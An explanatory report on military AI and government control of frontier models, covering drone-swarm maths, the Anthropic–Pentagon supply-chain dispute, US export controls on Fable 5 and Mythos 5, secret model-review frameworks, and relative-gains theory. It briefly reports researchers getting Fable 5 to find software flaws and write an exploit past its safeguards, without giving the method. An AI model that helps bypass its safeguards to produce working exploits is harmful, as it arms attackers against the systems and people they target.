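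Each force's numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 1 × 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. They may also cost less. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, and at that ratio the 950 drones would cost as much as about 200 jets.

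The nine-to-one advantage comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51. RAND thinks this is about as large an advantage as anyone can expect over a sophisticated opponent. Under the square law, doubling a force's quality offsets only a 41% increase in the enemy's numbers. A country with more factories and a good enough model could therefore beat one with a better model.

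But the law assumes that all the drones and jets fight from the start. If the drones arrived in two waves of 475, the jets would destroy both waves and have about 200 jets left. Better models might matter most for getting the whole swarm to the right place at the same time.

AI helps armies both to find enemy forces and to hide their own. It can search satellite images and radar faster than any analyst, but it can also coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. RAND doubts that the finders will win, partly because combining reports from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. An army rarely needs a perfect solution, though, which weakens this argument. RAND argues more convincingly that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have. Experience in Ukraine supports this. Ihor Matviyuk,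 who runs a drone company there, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

RAND expects senior officers to keep setting objectives and local units to keep deciding how to meet them. AI could make a headquarters much better at planning, but units at the front would still know things that the headquarters doesn't. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) also argues that the advantage will come from how armies combine people and machines, including whether their systems show commanders what is uncertain. RAND is fairly optimistic about cyber defence because AI could help programmers write code with fewer flaws.

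AI model quality helps in all four competitions but doesn't decide any of them. RAND recommends that the United States use AI for mass, deception, flexible command and cyber resilience, and expects the side that reorganises best to gain the advantage. RAND calls its assessment preliminary, and much of it rests on simple models and historical analogies because there has been no war between two large armies that both use AI well.

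Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, is more pessimistic about America's position. The United States had major leads in stealth and precision weapons in past eras, but Scharre expects no such advantage in drones and AI, which smaller states and armed groups can also get.

### Months of lead, years of absorption

American models have led Chinese ones by an average of seven months. How much of that an army can use depends on how fast it adopts them:

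head start in the field = lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

If American forces take 36 months to make good use of a new model and Chinese forces take 24, the American head start is 7 + 24 − 36, or minus five months. China would put its model to good use first, despite getting it later. These adoption times are invented, but the Pentagon's can be long. The replacement for its 1980s target database is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder, and the analyst's note about Minab had gone unused for about seven years. Probasco and colleagues warn that having the best AI companies doesn't mean the American military will deploy AI better than the PLA. Andrew Lohn goes further in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report for CSET, arguing that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit without a theory of how AI leads to victory.

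Hegseth wants to shorten the adoption time. He argues in the memorandum that "speed wins" and that the contest is over how quickly forces learn and deploy. The example supports him if the 30-day rule works as intended, because an adoption time of one month would give the United States a head start of 30 months. The PLA's short deadlines suggest that it also values speed.

Installing a model is only the first step in making good use of it. In February American forces had Claude, but their target list called a school a naval facility, and they would have had the same list with a newer model. The 30-day rule speeds up only installation, the easiest part of adoption, so an army that fixes its databases first may gain more than one that updates its models first.

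The Iran war is also poor evidence that speed brings victory. By July the Central Command chief had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". But Iran was much weaker than the United States, which could have bombed it heavily without AI. Speed could matter far more in a war between equals if the first few days decided which side kept its ships and satellites.

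The Pentagon seems to have drawn the opposite conclusion from Feldstein. According to Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, it ordered every service to adopt Maven by September 2026 on the grounds that targeting, even counting Minab, was better than it would have been without the system. Larry Lewis, who advised the government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters most. Without such checks, the Pentagon can't know whether its tools are improving.

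### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 and was the first frontier lab to put models on classified government networks. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Those limits conflicted with the January memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, gives the sequence:

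- **24 February.** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses".
- **26 February.** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March.** Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
- **6 March.** The department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. The war began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven. The Pentagon also barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to be labelled a supply chain risk, a term officials more often apply to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its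 fight with the Pentagon*).

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It argued that the government was punishing the company for its opinions and misusing a security law. The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges thought Anthropic mainly stood to lose money, while the government was buying technology in the middle of a war.

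The final rulings depended on how each law defines a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation of Anthropic, because the law behind it requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" and Anthropic was only enforcing its contract in good faith. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

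On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor who honestly and openly enforces restrictions doesn't pose the kind of risk the law covers.

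The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so on a literal reading they all manipulate their products. But the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, which a lab that accepts the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have, so rivals had a clear reason to accept. The Pentagon has planned to use Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on both classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

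### What a large civilian business changes

Anthropic could afford to refuse. Even if the Pentagon had paid all $200 million in a single year, the money would have been less than 0.6% of the company's revenue for the year to September 2026. A shipyard that builds only warships could not afford to refuse, because it would close if it lost its only customer.

The Pentagon's own purchases therefore gave it little power over Anthropic, but its power over other companies gave it more. A defence contractor that also has civilian customers may not want to use one AI model for the Pentagon and another for everyone else, so it may drop Claude altogether. Anthropic would then lose sales that the order never covered.

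The Pentagon could also do without Anthropic if other labs were willing to sell it a model nearly as good. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, Anthropic's refusal left little of the national interest unprotected as long as a rival could take its place. The same refusal from a lab years ahead of the rest would be a much bigger problem for the state. Such a lead would make the lab's model more of a strategic asset and give the lab more power to set conditions.

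Open-weight models avoid this kind of negotiation, because the developer can't take back a copy that an army has downloaded.

### Supplier or instrument

Buying from a company, even on harsh terms, doesn't amount to directing an industry. Four things help to tell them apart:

| What to check | Ordinary supplier | State direction | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What refusing costs the firm | The contract | Its other business too | The contract and contractors' Pentagon work |
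| Whether the firm can decline to supply | Yes | No, the state can compel it | It declined, and the Pentagon removed Claude |
| Who sets the rules for civilian customers | The firm | The state | Anthropic |
| Who pays for development | Customers and investors | Mostly the state | Mostly customers and investors |

On three of the four, Anthropic still looks like an ordinary supplier in a dispute with a customer. The exception is the consequences of refusing. A customer who dislikes a product normally just stops buying it and doesn't tell other companies where they may use it. The Pentagon has a reasonable security argument for restricting its contractors' use, since a contractor's software can end up in a weapon. But Judge Lin found a wish to make an example of the company, which that argument doesn't explain. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was closer to state direction,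 because it restricted Anthropic's sales to customers who had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

A legal order forcing a lab to supply the military, or to remove a safeguard for everyone, would be much stronger evidence of state direction than another large contract. In China, the most useful evidence would be what happens to a lab that turns down the PLA, since public tenders show only which companies want the work.

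## What government control of models shows about the contest

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over what the company's models would do for the military. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further by deciding who could use two of those models. China has restricted who may own or finance some of its AI companies. Actions like these are the most direct evidence of how governments see AI, but they are easy to over-interpret because governments intervene in many industries for ordinary reasons.

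### How an issue becomes a security matter

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitisation begins when someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state or its economy. If an audience accepts this, those in authority can take exceptional measures that people would normally reject. A warning that persuades nobody is only an attempt at securitisation. A cigarette tax isn't securitisation, although smoking kills millions of people, because parliaments pass such taxes in the ordinary way.

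Securitisation theory explains how people come to treat something as a security matter. It doesn't establish whether the threat is real, since a government can also securitise an imaginary one.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, applies the theory to frontier AI. It adds that fewer people end up making the decisions, with less debate and disclosure. Some of its evidence consists of name changes, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute becoming the AI Security Institute. Names are easy to change, so who has the final say is a better sign. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models, but security officials were gaining influence over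 the process.

The audience is harder to identify in this case. The Commerce Department acted through a private letter, so it took the exceptional measure before anyone had tried to persuade the public. Members of both parties later questioned the measure in Congress. Perhaps only a few senior officials mattered as an audience, in which case the theory applies only loosely.

Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, treats securitisation as a matter of degree. He puts the Manhattan Project near the most securitised end, energy production in the middle, and microelectronics and the internet near the least securitised end. A scale is more useful for AI than a yes-or-no classification because governments have done many different things at once.

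### Weak and strong evidence

The table runs from the actions that reveal least about a government's view of AI to those that reveal most.

| Action | Ordinary reason for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying models | Staff need software | The Pentagon's GenAI.mil |
| Subsidising labs | Jobs or spillovers | China's state fund for AI labs |
| Testing before release | Safety, as with medicines | The European Union's AI Act |
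| Deciding who may use a model | Keeping it from criminals | The limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| Compelling or excluding a firm | A contract dispute or a grudge | The June order to Anthropic |
| Owning a firm | Saving jobs | The US government's 10% of the chipmaker Intel |

An action is strong evidence that a government regards AI as strategic if governments that hold this view are much more likely to take it than governments that don't. For example, if 95% of governments that regard AI as strategic would buy AI models, and 90% of other governments would too, someone who starts out 50% sure that a government regards AI as strategic should be only about 51% sure after seeing it buy some. If 20% of governments that regard AI as strategic would bar all foreigners from a model, compared with 1% of others, seeing a government do so should move the same person from 50% to about 95% sure.

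These percentages are invented, and the 1% depends on how a government usually behaves. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump's AI policy continues his preference for governing through broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rules. If a government would treat many industries this way, its treatment of AI is less informative. If the 1% were 10%, the observer would be only 67% sure.

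State ownership belongs at the bottom of the table only when the government uses it to direct the company. Britain, for example, owned British Leyland but did not treat family cars as a source of national power.

### Executive Order 14409

Mythos Preview's hacking ability prompted the White House to act. Trump was due to sign an order in front of technology executives in May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours before, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and others. According to Lawfare, the loudest objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, which cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

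The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

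- ask whether an unreleased model is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. News reports usually describe the 30 days instead as coming before public release.

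Much of the rest of the order concerns dangers that countries share. Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, to help rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, and to prioritize prosecuting hackers who use AI. He also wrote of enhancing America's "global AI dominance", a goal about its position relative to other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

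Testing models before release doesn't by itself amount to securitisation. Under the AI Act, the European Union's AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, and the statute setting out these powers is public. RUSI contrasts this with the secret American threshold. Some of that secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test could teach attackers something or let developers train for it. Equal secrecy about the choice of trusted partners seems harder to justify. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, notes that the order has no criteria for choosing them.

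Trump also disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer.

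Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

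The regulation is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians. A more basic question is whether Anthropic had exported anything. When a customer in Toronto sends a question and receives an answer, the model stays in a data centre. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely isn't an export if no underlying technology is transferred. The bureau's November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies has much the same weakness.

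Export rules can also apply to serving foreigners inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The government could argue that answering questions releases the model, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. Export rules treat showing a foreigner a program's source code, which people can read, as a deemed export. They exempt object code, the version a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. But access to a model may give away more than access to an ordinary program does, since distillation works well enough that American labs have built defences against it.

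An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, shows that House members were also asking about the order within a week.

Section 1758 also requires officials to consider how far foreign countries have already developed a technology. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration with older models, and all of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. On this evidence, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not deny them this capability, because they could already get it from a Chinese model.

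Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was testing a claim against its own product. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The better defence of the order is that officials feared what the next bypass might reveal. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and no Chinese lab had an equivalent.

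### What came back, and for whom

The government lifted the restrictions in stages.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | A few trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved American organisations |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from needing a licence for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases.

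Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export it. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, report malicious activity and coordinate on future models. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for access.

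Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and offered them computing power for research.

The government therefore gave up the formal restriction but kept some of what it had wanted. It is hard to tell how much, because Anthropic had been limiting Mythos before any official asked. In September, the company released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That may reflect the agreement with Lutnick, its own caution, or both.

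### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model to only a small group, at the government's request. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* puts the group at about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The list was secret, and nobody could apply to join it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted it as the quickest way to a wider release but objected to making the process permanent. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

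No published order compelled OpenAI to wait. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could reasonably guess what might happen if it refused.

Around the beginning of August, the administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models and told a handful of companies at a meeting that it wouldn't publish the document. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that firms that weren't at the meeting might avoid the reviews because they knew too little about them. OpenAI did submit its Astra model, and Altman called the process productive. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose that a review happened.

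A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records in September. They revealed very little, judging by *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

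Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January 2027. Several of them had criticised the June letter, so hearings seem likely. But the framework is still the president's, and a law to replace it would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### China's measures

Beijing has concentrated on companies and their owners more than on users. In 2026 it blocked the sale to Meta of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. Foreign investment in Moonshot reportedly needs official approval. Officials have also reportedly discussed restricting exports of the country's top models. These measures differ in how firm they are:

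| Measure | Status | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the Manus sale | Decision about one company | Foreign ownership |
| Approval for investment in Moonshot | Reported requirement | Foreign money |
| Export rules on AI hacking technology | Draft, October 2026 | Foreign access to hacking tools |
| Limits on exporting top models | Reported talks | Foreign access to general models |

Of these cases, the Manus sale is the best evidence, because Beijing stopped it after the private company's owners had agreed to it. Manus builds applications, so Beijing's concern apparently extends beyond frontier models and chips. The decision fits a state that wants to keep skilled people and technical knowledge from moving to a rival, though governments also block foreign takeovers for other reasons, including pride and domestic politics.

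The approval requirement is weaker evidence because many governments screen foreign investment. How much it shows depends on how often Beijing refuses. If Beijing approves nearly every investor, the requirement is mostly a formality. If it turns away American money while a lab is short of funds for computing power, it is accepting slower progress in return for control.

Reported talks are even weaker evidence, because officials discuss many rules they never adopt. A ban on exporting top models would also conflict with how Chinese labs do business. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro even after Beijing proposed its October rules. To be effective, a ban would have to stop labs from publishing their best models. The labs would lose many foreign users, and China would lose the influence it gains when other countries build on its models. A ban despite these losses would be stronger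 evidence of strategic competition than anything Beijing has done so far.

American restrictions on users and Chinese restrictions on owners may reflect the same concern. The leading American models are closed, so Washington can make a developer cut off access by sending it a letter. China's best-known models are often open, so Beijing has more power over the people and companies that will make the next models than over who uses the current ones.

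### Why Washington acted

If security was the real reason for the June order, we would expect the government to treat models with similar abilities similarly and to relax the limits once the danger fell. It roughly did both. OpenAI faced limits within two weeks, and Fable 5 came back after Anthropic improved its safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. A White House official told Politico that it was a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

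But the order suited that aim poorly because it singled out foreigners rather than criminals. Kessler said no other department had to approve it, and the government hasn't published its evaluation. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. Officials may have known something worse that they couldn't reveal, but outsiders can't check.

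Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. The Pentagon had been feuding with the company since February. In April the White House made a former Anthropic researcher resign days after he began running CAISI, and some officials attributed his removal to the feud. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme case of national security hawkishness.

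The limits on GPT-5.6 are strong evidence against the idea that a grudge against Anthropic fully explains the government's actions. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats them as showing that the government wasn't singling Anthropic out. The blogger longerramblings, in *Fables*, agrees that a more general principle was at work, but points out that Anthropic faced a much harsher measure than OpenAI did. Hostility could explain that difference, but so could timing. Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 wasn't, and it is easier to ask a company to delay a launch than to get it to withdraw a product.

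Protectionism is the weakest explanation, because a government that wanted to help American AI companies would hardly switch off one of their best products worldwide. RANE argues that such limits hand Chinese rivals a victory. Chinese models already process about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies too.

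The government might still have wanted to favour American users over foreign ones. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, so they could repair their systems while allied organisations waited. That looks more like pursuing relative gains than protecting an industry. But American organisations are easier for American officials to vet, and the government never said it wanted allies to fall behind.

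The most likely explanation is that officials had a real security concern and handled it hastily, and the feud may have affected how hard they pressed. Leicht takes a similar view in *Locked Down*. He calls the government's moves "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and sees them as scrambles that officials often partly reverse, though each one leaves the government with a little more control.

### Licensing without a licensing law

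Whatever the motive, the government may have created a licensing system. Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the "voluntary" order had become involuntary, and that it had a serious defect because nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball had a stake in the outcome, since he had announced that he was joining OpenAI, whose model the government was holding back (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). Still, the later refusal to publish the framework supports his complaint that the requirements were unknown.

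Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the result a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor. He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches nearly the same conclusion. In it, Adam Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries that a president could secretly approve one company's model and block its competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election.

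The administration can reply that no law requires a company to submit a model. Conner calls the June order to Anthropic a stark contradiction of Trump's promise not to create licensing, but the promise didn't cover the law that Lutnick used. These points make a fairly good legal defence, but they are much weaker as a description of a company's choices. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

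The decisive test of whether the review system is voluntary would be whether a lab could release a covered model without asking the government first and face no consequences. Because reviews are confidential, outsiders might not know that a lab hadn't asked.

Some critics accept licensing but object to this way of doing it. In *The Once and Future Fable 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of Ball's description but thinks some limits on the most capable models are inevitable and could be done well. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to act because the next administration could undo anything based on executive orders.

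Kessler doubts that more regulation means more security. He has a point about speed, since a law written around the hacking abilities of April's models would have been out of date by December. Conner's proposal would partly address this by letting the executive temporarily restrict a model within hours. The government would then have to justify the restriction within weeks, with compulsory disclosure and court review, and Conner might also let Congress overrule the decision.

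### From control to ownership

Leicht expects governments to take more control of AI. He argues that states have always tried to monopolise the means of violence, and that AI is easier to control than the printing press was because it needs huge data centres and constant investment. He describes the relationship between Washington and the labs as already nearly a public-private partnership. Since he thinks the trend is unavoidable, he wants to divide the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside groups. The treatment of CAISI suggests that power was becoming more concentrated instead.

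His prediction is strongest for closed American models and weaker for open Chinese ones, which anyone with enough chips can run. Mowshowitz cites the argument that banning open models would do little about the dangers unless China and other countries cooperated. The US government could stop Americans from using open models, but Americans weren't the main worry.

Outright nationalisation would go further than anything either government has done to a leading lab. RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have been open to taking stakes in AI companies, following the Intel deal. A minority stake may be just an investment, but full ownership would let the state choose what a lab researches and prevent refusals of military work like Anthropic's.

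Ownership would also be expensive, because foreign companies might stop doing business with a lab that the US government owned, and taxpayers would then have to replace the money those companies had paid. Washington has shown that it can influence releases with letters and requests, which cost it almost nothing. A government with that much control has little reason to buy a lab unless it wants to change what the lab invents.

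### What a government's belief proves

The June order is strong evidence that senior American officials regard frontier models as strategic, but much weaker evidence that they are right. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Encryption software spread anyway, and the government relaxed most of the restrictions as online commerce came to depend on it. The controls showed what officials feared, but not that restricting exports would make the country safer.

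It is also a mistake to infer that an AI technology is unimportant because a government does nothing about it. Germany's supply of nitrates was strategic before the First World War, whether or not its government was paying attention.

Judging whether the officials were right requires applying Ding and Dafoe's three factors to the model itself. Mythos 5 plainly scores high on importance. Its score for externality is less obvious, because companies were already protecting some of the national interest before the government stepped in. Anthropic had limited access at some cost to its sales, and researchers at Amazon had found the weakness in Fable 5. The rivalry factor depends on whether keeping the model from foreigners would have left America's rivals worse off than America, and nobody has published evidence of that.

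Government action that looks like evidence of rivalry can also create that rivalry. The June order gave every country that relied on American models a new reason to worry about depending on them. RUSI reports that the cut-off strengthened calls for AI sovereignty in Europe, and that a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Treating the American order and the European reaction as separate signs that AI is strategic would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

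## How security interest changes the aims of firms and states

A chip company deciding whether to make a sale asks what it will earn. A government that fears the buyer's country also counts what the buyer will gain, so it may block a sale that would make its own country richer. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this concern into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988):

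*U* = *V* − *k* × (*W* − *V*)

*V* is the state's own gain from a deal, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. *U* is what the deal is worth to the state after allowing for that concern.

Say a chip sale brings the seller's country 10 and the buyer's country 14. The selling firm cares only about its own part of the 10, so it accepts. A state with a *k* of 3 values the sale at 10 − 3 × (14 − 10), or −2, and refuses. With any *k* below 2.5, it would allow the sale.

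Better terms could also change the answer. If the buyer pays 1 more, the gains become 11 and 13, and the state with a *k* of 3 values the sale at 5. This works less well when the buyer's gain is military, because a government may refuse to face a stronger army for any sum of money.

Companies, like states, can care about relative gains, because in a market that tips toward one winner, a firm loses when its rival gains users. Security interest changes whose gains count as a loss. Anthropic would rather OpenAI didn't have Anthropic's best ideas, but a US official worried about China might be glad if both American labs had them.

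### When refusing a deal makes sense

Grieco wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own gains would be large. But under his formula, a state can accept some deals in which its partner gains more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gives the example of a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60. With a *k* of 0.7, the state still values the deal at 0.5 and should accept.

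Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco ignores what happens if the state refuses. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains more. Similarly, refusing to sell the chip in the example above is worth 0 only if the buyer then gets nothing. If the buyer can get a somewhat worse chip elsewhere and gain 5 from it, refusing leaves the seller's country with 0 − 3 × (5 − 0), or −15. Allowing the sale leaves it with −2, so even a government that cares this much about its relative position should allow it. This is a good reason for American law to make officials consider foreign availability before they restrict an export.

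Replying to Grieco in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but shows that they matter much less with more than two. In the chip sale, if the seller fears a third country as much as it fears the buyer, and that country gains nothing, the seller's rivals gain 7 on average, which is less than the seller's 10. With a *k* of 3, the deal is worth 10 − 3 × (7 − 10), or 19, to the seller. A state that refuses every deal in which its partner does better will fall behind countries that trade with each other.

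How far this applies to AI depends on how many countries matter. South Korea has several neighbours to worry about and many customers for its memory chips. But American and Chinese officials mostly measure themselves against each other, which is close to the two-state case where Snidal agrees with Grieco.

Earlier writers had mostly explained the concern by what states want. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) instead explains it by the constraints states face, especially whether force is a real option. A rival that grows richer is dangerous if it can turn the money into a successful attack. If war would ruin both sides anyway, the extra money adds much less to the threat the rival poses, and *k* should be low. On this view, nuclear weapons may have made it safer for great powers to trade with each other. An AI system that could find every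 enemy submarine would make trade more dangerous, because it would make a first strike more tempting.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco, Powell and Snidal set out their remaining disagreements. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about larger numbers of states didn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell's reply seems the most useful for AI because it treats *k*, the weight a state gives to relative gains, as something that can change rather than a fixed taste. Officials who want to know whether a chip sale is dangerous should ask what the buyer could do by force with what it gains.

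Some goods are competitive whatever states want. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that dividing any good is ultimately relative. While TSMC's factories are full, a chip that goes to a Chinese lab is one that an American lab can't have. This rivalry over a scarce input would ease if TSMC built more factories, but a fear of attack would not.

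### A race in which safety costs speed

Security interest can also change how carefully people build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

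The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

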